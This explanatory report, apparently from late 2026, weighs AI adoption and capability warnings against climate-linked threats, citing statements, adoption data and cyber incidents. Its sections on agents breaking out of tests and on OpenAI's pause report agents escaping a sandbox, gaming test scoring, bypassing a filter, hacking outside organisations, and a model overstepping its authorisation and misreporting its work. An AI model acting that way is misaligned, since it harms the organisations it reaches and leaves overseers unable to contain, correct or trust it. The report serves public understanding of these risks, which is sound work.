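# Are warnings about fast AI adoption justified, and how do they weigh against sea-level rise and food shortages?

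## What are experts warning about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks such as writing, programming, planning and research, which until recently only people could do. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models. Many of these systems now work as agents, which means they can take a goal, work out many steps on their own, run code and use the web. Since 2023, researchers and the heads of these companies have publicly warned that AI could do severe harm. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the warnings became more frequent and much more specific.

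People tend to compare warnings about fast AI adoption with dangers they already know, such as sea-level rise and food shortages. Sea-level rise threatens coastal cities and farmland over decades and centuries. Food shortages could follow if drought, heat or floods ruined the harvest in the same season in several breadbaskets, the regions that grow much of the world's traded grain. Scientists have long records of tides and harvests but no comparable record for AI, so any comparison has to start with what exactly people fear.

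### Two different warnings

The public debate conflates two claims. One concerns adoption, the spread of AI use among people, firms and governments. The claim is that organisations are handing work to AI faster than anyone can test it, secure it or write rules for it. The other concerns trajectory, the direction and speed of growth in AI capabilities. The fear is that developers are heading towards systems that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down, which researchers call loss of control.

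A hospital chain shows how the two come apart. Suppose all progress in AI stopped tomorrow. The chain could still connect today's agents to patient records and drug orders before anyone had checked how often they make mistakes, or how easily an intruder could hijack them. Patients would come to harm, and the adoption warning would be right even though no more powerful system ever appeared. Now suppose that the hospital chain and every other customer refuse to buy AI at all, while one company keeps its best model in-house and sets it to designing a better one, which then designs a better one again. Adoption is close to zero, and the trajectory warning could still come true. Stricter purchasing rules would protect the patients but would do nothing about the company's private model. (In practice the two are linked, since sales help to pay for the next model.)

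In most of the well-known statements, the signatories worry about what AI developers will build next. Hardly any of them ask banks, schools or hospitals to adopt AI more slowly.

### The vocabulary of risk

A hazard is something that can do harm, such as a storm surge, a failed monsoon or a program that can break into computers. Exposure is the people and property a hazard can reach. A storm surge destroys little on an empty coast, and a hacking program does little damage when computers are well defended. A dangerous trajectory in AI development increases the hazard, while hasty adoption increases the exposure.

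A probability means little without the period it covers. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, and one year does not affect the next, the chance that it happens at least once is about 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century. A 10% risk from AI within ten years is therefore quite a different level of danger from a 10% risk of a coastal flood by 2100.

Severe harm here means serious loss for many people that a society can still absorb, such as a cyberattack that shuts a country's hospitals for a week. Catastrophe means harm on a very large scale, and each study sets its own threshold. *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* (Rai, 2026) describes a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland that set it at more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. A disaster can pass the financial threshold with far fewer deaths, as Hurricane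 Katrina did in 2005, when it killed fewer than 2,000 people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Much confusion about AI risk comes from people mistaking one of these terms for another.

### What the signatories asked for

The modern series of warnings began in the spring of 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists, including Elon Musk, signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement, which many leaders of those companies did sign. The signatories ranked the danger that AI could wipe out humanity with pandemics and nuclear war, and said that governments and others around the world should treat reducing it as a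 priority.

The statement is only one sentence long. Matt O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that hundreds of people had signed it, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. It proposed no specific remedy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, said he had kept the text short so that scientists who disagreed about the likeliest dangers and the best solutions could all sign. The warning was about where AI was heading, and Hendrycks said nobody thought the ChatGPT of the day posed such a threat.

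Later appeals were more concrete. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government was slow. He pointed out that within four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and he likened political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello.

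On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down later if necessary, not a pause now. People with very different fears could support this weaker request.

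The statement was hard to dismiss as the view of a few dissidents because its signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. One copy lists 1,171 employees, and by early September Fortune (2026) put the number at more than 1,300. The companies were more reserved. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI's reply that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Among the personal comments under the statement, the closest to a warning about adoption came from Laura Weidinger of Google, who wanted people to be deliberate about how AI "is introduced to the world".

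Adoption and exposure were much more prominent in an August 2026 open letter that leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed with dozens of other organisations. According to Rai's summary, the signatories warned that defenders might have only months to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks, and that hospitals and public institutions still ran on outdated software. They called for replacing the old systems, fixing known flaws, paying for security staff and sharing information about threats.

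The argument reached a mass audience in early September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and said he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless developers found much more robust methods of alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

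A few days later, Amodei (2026) published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's judgement, but readers will know by September 2027 whether AI has become that capable.

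He asked for three things:

- Each frontier company should give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
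- Democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

"Pacing does not mean halting", he insisted. He said he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their dangers, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thought an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. His whole case depends on that claim, and if another year turns out not to help alignment research much, slowing down will reduce the risk less than he hopes.

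### At the Security Council, and after

On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting France had convened. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, reported Amodei's warning that AI, "if managed poorly", could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." He also warned that one person, company or country might use the most powerful models to impose its will on everyone else.

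Their requests, reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), were modest compared with that language, and neither man asked the Council to stop anything. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, and for common tests for misuse and loss of control.

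Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, went further. He wanted a shared definition of AI incidents and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice, saying that they had chosen the race and that it "is not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

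Governments disagree about global AI regulation. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Britain and France backed international rules and that China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and emergency response. The United States opposed any global regulator. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reported that President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

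At a summit in Dublin in October, Hassabis called the recent hacking incidents early warning shots, said that major ones could come as early as 2027, and proposed an international body to assess and certify powerful systems. In November, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps to an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pace the frontier more generally. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Amodei asserts that companies can build AI safely but doesn't explain why he believes it. Mowshowitz also judged that the companies were already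 giving evaluators less than the full access they had promised.

Between 2023 and late 2026, some of the same people went from naming a priority to asking for binding law. Many others reject the warnings or distrust the people who issue them. Some AI researchers doubt that present methods lead to uncontrollable systems. As early as 2023, critics complained that talk of extinction advertises the product and distracts from harms AI already causes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but he notes that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. At the Security Council, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face and so had more reason than most to be alarmed, rejected "fear-based narratives". dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)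 reports that he considers unequal access to powerful AI the biggest risk, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

### The comparison with climate change

Bill McKibben, whose 1989 book *The End of Nature* warned early about global warming, signed the 2023 statement. He told O'Brien that, after the world failed to heed those early warnings, it seemed smart to think AI through before it was "a done deal".

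In September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the UN, Chico Harlan of the New York Times asked whether AI had overtaken climate change among the gravest threats to humanity. The Star also ran his article, as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, told Harlan that AI poses the greater risk of ending humanity. The week before, Leah Stokes, who teaches environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had argued that AI was taking up all the attention while climate change was already killing people. She pointed to that summer's deadly heatwaves in Europe and a disaster in Nepal, where ice had collapsed.

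Ord and Stokes disagree less than they seem to, because Ord ranks the two threats by the worst harm each could cause and Stokes ranks them by the harm people can already observe. Someone could accept both rankings and still not know where to spend the next dollar on prevention.

Other scholars in Harlan's article suggested that an AI disaster could be gradual and climate change unpredictable. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described people automating one process after another until the whole system runs by itself, and then something goes wrong. In that scenario, adoption itself creates the danger, even without a sudden leap in capability. Harlan reported some progress on climate, since scientists who once projected about 4°C of warming above pre-industrial levels now expect about 2.6°C under current policies. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had argued a year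 earlier that climate change would not wipe out humanity. Katherine Richardson, an earth-system scientist at the University of Copenhagen, was less reassured. She said that civilisation developed within a narrow band of temperatures and that nobody knows whether people can thrive in a world two or three degrees warmer. She feared that people could lose control of warming, much as others fear losing control of AI.

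Trump dismissed the AI warnings as coming from the same people who had said climate change would end the world. Climate change is too broad to weigh against AI as a single risk. Sea-level rise is among its slowest effects and one of the hardest to reverse, while a run of failed harvests could raise food prices around the world within a year.

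## Is AI being adopted faster than it can be made safe?

The adoption warning is easier to check than the trajectory warning because it concerns the present. Researchers can count AI users, examine what they let AI do, and add up the damage so far.

### How far AI has spread

OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. A year later it had 100 million weekly users, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026). The number reached 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025, so each doubling took six to nine months. Over the next year it rose by only half, to 1.2 billion. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

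The ChatGPT figures are OpenAI's own, and a weekly user may have asked only for a recipe. But people bring it more serious questions than they used to. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* quotes Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, as saying that users have moved into health and finance. He also claimed that ChatGPT now handles about one search-like query for every five on Google, though the company has not explained how it made the comparison.

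National surveys measure adoption without relying on companies' own user counts. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code) in August 2024. A year later their survey put the share at about 55%. In their comparison with older technologies, about 20% of adults used a personal computer three years after IBM began selling its first in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. Generative AI has therefore spread faster than either, but it was also easier to take up. In 1984 an IBM PC cost well over a thousand dollars and even a cheap home computer about $200, whereas most people today can use a chatbot for free on a phone they already own.

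Businesses appear to be adopting AI much more slowly. Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has regularly asked a large sample of firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. About 4% said yes at first and about 10% two years later. In late 2025, the Bureau broadened the question to cover AI in any business function, which added marketing, accounting and recruitment, and the share rose to about 18%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the new wording, so joining the two series would show a surge in adoption that didn't happen. The Bureau also counts firms rather than workers, so a bakery with four staff counts as much as a bank.

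Part of the gap between people and firms therefore comes from how AI use is defined. An accountant who asks ChatGPT to tidy up an email is a user, but her firm may truthfully answer that it does not use AI. The firm may not even know that she does. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns of "shadow AI", which is staff using tools that their employer has not approved, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

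The rest of the gap is real, because to get much out of AI a firm has to connect it to its own records, decide who answers for mistakes, retrain people and often reorganise the work. Factory owners faced the same problem with electricity. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that around 1900, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories. Owners gained little from the motors until they redesigned their buildings.

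AI may not take as long, because suppliers can now switch on agents inside products that firms already have. OpenAI introduced a personal agent called a dot in September 2026, at first only for its more expensive plans. *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (Mediasat, 2026) reports that by December OpenAI had opened dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, and that dots are on by default in workspaces on ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. A company could start using agents without anyone there having decided to. Still, only about one in twelve ChatGPT users pays, and *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) cites a Microsoft estimate that only 17.8% of working-age people worldwide use AI.

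### The case that firms move too slowly

Some business advisers think most companies should adopt AI faster. Ryan McManus, who heads the New York chapter of an association of company directors, argues in Lichtenberg's *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (2026) that delay is the greater danger outside the AI laboratories. He says that competitors will not wait and that some apparent caution is managers protecting themselves. McManus advises boards on AI for a living, so he has an interest in faster adoption.

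The figures he gives also support the opposite view. AI is the top agenda item for 65% of public company directors, yet only 22% of S&P 500 companies disclose that their board oversees it, and only 29% of leaders say their boards have the right expertise. Companies in that position could take too long to find good uses for AI and also approve bad ones too quickly.

The argument for adopting AI quickly is strongest in computer security. In a pilot, the NCSC used frontier AI to search government code for flaws and found hundreds of potential problems that attackers might otherwise have found first. The NCSC also warns that a gap is opening between organisations that defend themselves with AI and those with weak security. Keeping AI out of a hospital that runs old software does not make its patients safer if attackers use AI.

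The same organisation can adopt AI both too fast and too slowly, but its ability to check the AI systems it has installed matters more than its speed.

### How speed turns into harm

Competition puts pressure on testing before anything else. Suppose two companies each need three months to test a new model properly. If one cuts this to six weeks, it reaches customers earlier, and the other must lose business or cut its own tests. Both might prefer that everyone test for three months, but neither can bring that about alone. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described the same problem. Torreggiani and colleagues compare it with the age of steam, when industrialists argued that rapid innovation made safety rules obsolete, and boilers went on exploding into the early 1900s. People with little say in the matter were hurt, while the owners who moved first profited.

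Hurried users also give AI systems too much access. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent acts by itself. With the user's permission, a dot can use stored passwords to sign in to websites and can make purchases, although the user has to confirm each payment. Small error rates add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and mistakes are independent, about 5% of its fifty-step tasks will contain at least one mistake. Such mistakes matter far more when the agent can delete patient records than when it can only read a calendar.

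Giving an AI agent access to everything is quicker than working out exactly what it needs for its job. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners advise organisations not to grant agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security* (2026) says that some early business users had already made agents administrators just to get them working.

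Dependence on a few models is harder to notice because it does not change the average amount of harm. If 100 hospitals each run their own software, with an independent 1% chance of serious failure in any year, an average of one hospital fails each year and its patients go to the next one. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If all 100 instead rely on the same AI model, also with a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still one hospital a year, but in one year out of a hundred they all fail together and the patients have nowhere to go. A manager who looks only at her own hospital would see no difference, because its risk is 1% in both cases.

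Shared software already creates this problem. On 21 October 2026, several European governments took websites offline after researchers, with the help of AI, found long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Each government had sensibly chosen a popular tool, but they all had to react to the same flaws at once.

The last step is that people lose the skill to check AI's work. Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers. A Ford vice-president later said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would produce a good product. Ford rehired veterans, who trained the systems and taught younger staff, and it has since returned to the top of a leading ranking of vehicle quality. It could repair the mistake because the people who knew the work were still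 available, which might not have been true ten years later.

There is some medical evidence for this too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop, but the doctors were experienced specialists and the drop took only a few months.

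Defenders can also hurt themselves by rushing. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft services, banks and US air traffic control, and many people blamed AI attacks. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* says the more likely cause was security updates that companies and agencies had rushed out to stay ahead of such attacks.

### When agents broke out of their tests

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 did not involve customers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to isolate them from the outside world. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through a message board they improvised. It concluded that the attack probably grew out of the agents'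 efforts to game the test's scoring system, and that some agents had recognised their actions as unethical but continued.

OpenAI was also slow to notice. The company says its agents began using unauthorised channels in May, but it found out only in mid-July, after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The UN's scientific panel on AI counted the incident among "the clearest real-world warnings yet" that people could lose control of AI, though researchers still disagree about how much it proves.

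More cases became public in the following months. Australia revealed that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Researchers reported that from April to June OpenAI's agents had bypassed a filter meant to keep them out of a public data hub run by the UN's trade and development body, and had accessed the hub over 16,000 times. Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during security tests. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

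Nobody has linked a death to any of these episodes, and the known consequences are mostly investigations, repairs and lost trust. They are worrying mainly because the world's best-resourced AI companies failed to contain their own systems under conditions they had designed. An ordinary business that installs an agent has fewer experts to watch it.

Slower adoption would not have prevented any of these failures. They support the trajectory warning more directly, and are relevant to adoption only because they show how little even the makers know about what their agents are doing.

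### The break-ins of autumn 2026

Most of the damage outside the laboratories came from people who intended it. In August Taiwan said that AI agents had helped attackers target government systems (Abdullahi, *Taiwan Reports AI-Agent Cyberattacks on Government Networks*, 2026). In October someone used a freely available AI security-testing tool to expose data on more than 65,000 people at South Korean financial institutions. In November Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto, in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026), adds that such tools trade stealth for speed, so even successful attacks leave a conspicuous trail for investigators.

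National agencies then confirmed that these were not isolated cases. Italy's cyber agency described campaigns in which autonomous agents let less organised attackers work effectively and at scale. Its director general warned business and public leaders that neglected old systems "can become fatal", according to Yeni Şafak's *Italy Warns of Autonomous AI Agents in Cyberattacks*. On 30 November CISA said it had responded to "numerous" AI-assisted incidents at US federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but would not say how many. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) lists breaches in the same weeks at the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, the CIA and elsewhere, but it is unclear how many involved AI.

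Canada announced on the same day that it had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks, apparently by attackers using AI. AFP's *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026) reports that the government took one target, a portal for export controls, offline and had restored it by the Saturday. The European Commission said it had suffered an AI-assisted attack in October. Britain's welfare department took some services offline after another such attack, though the attackers do not seem to have obtained personal data.

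Reuters tried to measure the surge by asking 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October. Some of their answers appear in The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026):

| Firm | Change in incidents, October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | more than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | up 72% | October 2025 |
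| LevelBlue | up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | up 41%, severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | flat | October 2025 |
| Huntress | flat | October 2025 |

Sygnia's chief executive said that his firm turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. When one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the criminals replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity.

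There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The firms sell protection, so they benefit from alarm. They counted all break-ins, whether or not AI was involved, and if a firm turns clients away, its caseload no longer measures demand. The firms' numbers also differ by more than chance alone would explain, perhaps because they have different kinds of customers. Rapid7's figures are probably the most informative, because they separate minor intrusions from severe ones, and only the minor ones rose.

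According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA found that new AI tools do not change attackers' methods or the weaknesses they exploit, but let them work at "greater speed and scale". In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects attackers to become faster and more efficient while keeping much the same goals. The FBI says one popular tool works even for users with minimal technical expertise, so more people can now attempt an attack. Defenders also have less time to respond. Canadian officials handled cases where attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours, which is less time than many organisations need to get the right people on a call.

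Here the warning about fast adoption applies to criminals rather than to most of their victims. Most victims had left known flaws unrepaired for years, and criminals then adopted AI faster than the victims could catch up. "AI did not create these cyber security weaknesses; it revealed them," the NCSC wrote in its annual review. AI also made the weaknesses easier to exploit, so flaws that had been tolerable became harmful. Agencies that had put off replacing old systems had counted on having more time.

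### Deaths that families link to chatbots

A different kind of harm arises when a product works roughly as its makers intended and a vulnerable person relies on it. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT for months, sued OpenAI over his suicide, and more families followed. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several cases, including Garcia's, so no court ruled on what had caused the deaths in those cases.

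We cannot tell from individual cases whether chatbots increase the number of suicides. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, a group of 1.2 billion people would have more than 100,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those who died would have used ChatGPT recently simply because so many people do. Chatbots might push some people towards suicide and talk others out of it. To find the net effect, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without access to chatbots, and the chatbot companies hold most of the records needed.

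In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week. If a model responds badly to one in a thousand of them, it fails about 1,200 people in crisis every week. As in the hospital example, all of these people depend on a single system. When a company changes how the model talks, the change affects all of them at once, so one good correction can also reach everybody.

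### Are young workers losing jobs?

People also fear that AI is eliminating entry-level jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with occupations where it can do few. In the first version of the paper, after controlling for changes that affected a whole firm, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the others since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

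However, ChatGPT appeared just as US interest rates were rising sharply and technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring spree. Comparing workers within the same firm removes the effect of that firm having a bad year, but not the effect of many firms deciding at once to stop hiring junior programmers because borrowing had become expensive. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their actual use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found essentially no effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

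Both results can be true, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without harming its current employees, and the Danish records mostly cover people with jobs. The Danish data also end before AI agents became common. So far, the evidence suggests that employment has fallen among young people in a few occupations, with AI as one plausible cause, but not that unemployment is widespread.

But even a narrow loss could matter later for safety, because experienced engineers like the ones Ford brought back start as junior engineers. If firms stop training beginners because AI can do their work, they will eventually run short of people who can tell when the AI is wrong, and monthly employment reports would not show the shortage in time.

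### OpenAI's pause and the shelved model

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's internal research models exploited a wrong setting and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. After tightening its controls and barring these models from the internet during training, it resumed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on 1 October. At about the same time METR and Redwood Research, another group that tests AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems.

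Late in September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including on honesty. OpenAI's own explanation was milder: the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Both are serious faults in an agent, because its supervisor depends on its reports. If it oversteps its instructions and then misdescribes what it did, the supervisor may never learn that anything needs correcting.

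The interruption was short, and as of early December OpenAI is training, releasing and selling again. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before its rival Anthropic first sold shares to the public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI made its dots available to many more customers.

This episode offers evidence for both sides. Despite fierce commercial competition, OpenAI found a fault before release and gave up a launch, which is what safety testing is for. It then released a successor only about seven weeks later. The engineers may have fixed the problem in that time, but the public has to take OpenAI's word for it, and the company had a strong commercial reason to be quick. The fuller access for outside evaluators that Amodei asked for would help most in a case like this.

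### How large the harm is so far

Leaving aside AI's growing use of electricity, the known harm is real but still far below the MIT FutureTech survey's threshold for a catastrophe, which is a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The largest single loss in the autumn wave was the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Nobody has shown that AI played a decisive part in that theft, and even if AI had carried it out alone, it would take about seventeen thefts of that size to reach $100 billion. The deaths that families attribute to chatbots are tragedies, but the publicly known cases total far fewer than a million.

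Most of the other damage was temporary. A portal went offline and came back, a government notified people that strangers had their data, and security staff worked through the night. Britain's NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks during its review year and judged 80 of them nationally significant. Most of the successful attacks still relied on known flaws, weak passwords or tricking people.

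The true total is probably higher than the known one. OpenAI missed its own agents' unauthorised activity for about two months, and CISA won't publish a count. Some errors inflate the known total, since journalists and victims now readily suspect AI when there is an outage. Either kind of error could easily hide a doubling in ordinary break-ins, but probably not a disaster that killed a million people.

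These figures also cover a very short period. Businesses have used agents with wide access for only a year or two, and the surge in attacks began in October. So short a record is a poor guide to the worst that more capable systems could do, especially while attacks are still increasing. It does justify better security, narrower permissions and slower approval of agents in hospitals, banks and government offices, because the failures there are already happening and the remedies are well known.

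## How could AI progress lead to a catastrophe?

AI has so far done little harm compared with what the warnings describe, so the warning about its trajectory depends on events that have not happened yet. Researchers usually describe these as chains of events, each making the next possible. The four most common chains are deliberate misuse, loss of control, slow dependence on automated systems that then fail, and the concentration of power in a few hands. In each chain, some early steps have already happened, but the last ones are conjecture.

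A route to catastrophe that requires several steps is less likely than any one of those steps. If it requires five, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. But faster AI progress could make several steps easier at once and leave people less time to intervene. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems that do AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months.

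### Biological and cyber attacks

One fear is that an AI model could give people who want to kill on a very large scale the practical knowledge to make biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo lacked that knowledge. In the early 1990s it tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin and failed, although it had money and trained scientists. Even with an AI model's help, attackers would still have to make and release a dangerous pathogen, and it would have to spread faster than health services could respond.

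AI models do well in written tests of laboratory biology, but someone with good instructions can still fail at the practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with that work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from genetic material.

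Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or four or five people in each. The AI group did somewhat better in four of the five tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though even that could be chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

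The mid-2025 models in the trial did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real doubling of the success rate. Those models are also well over a year old, and the trial did not test how much AI would help a trained biologist, who starts with far more of the needed skills.

The final link is easier to imagine, because Covid-19 killed millions of people before most of the world had access to a vaccine. AI might speed up vaccine design as much as virus design, but a virus copies itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines, ship them and inject them one person at a time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a threat that AI could accelerate more than the defence against it.

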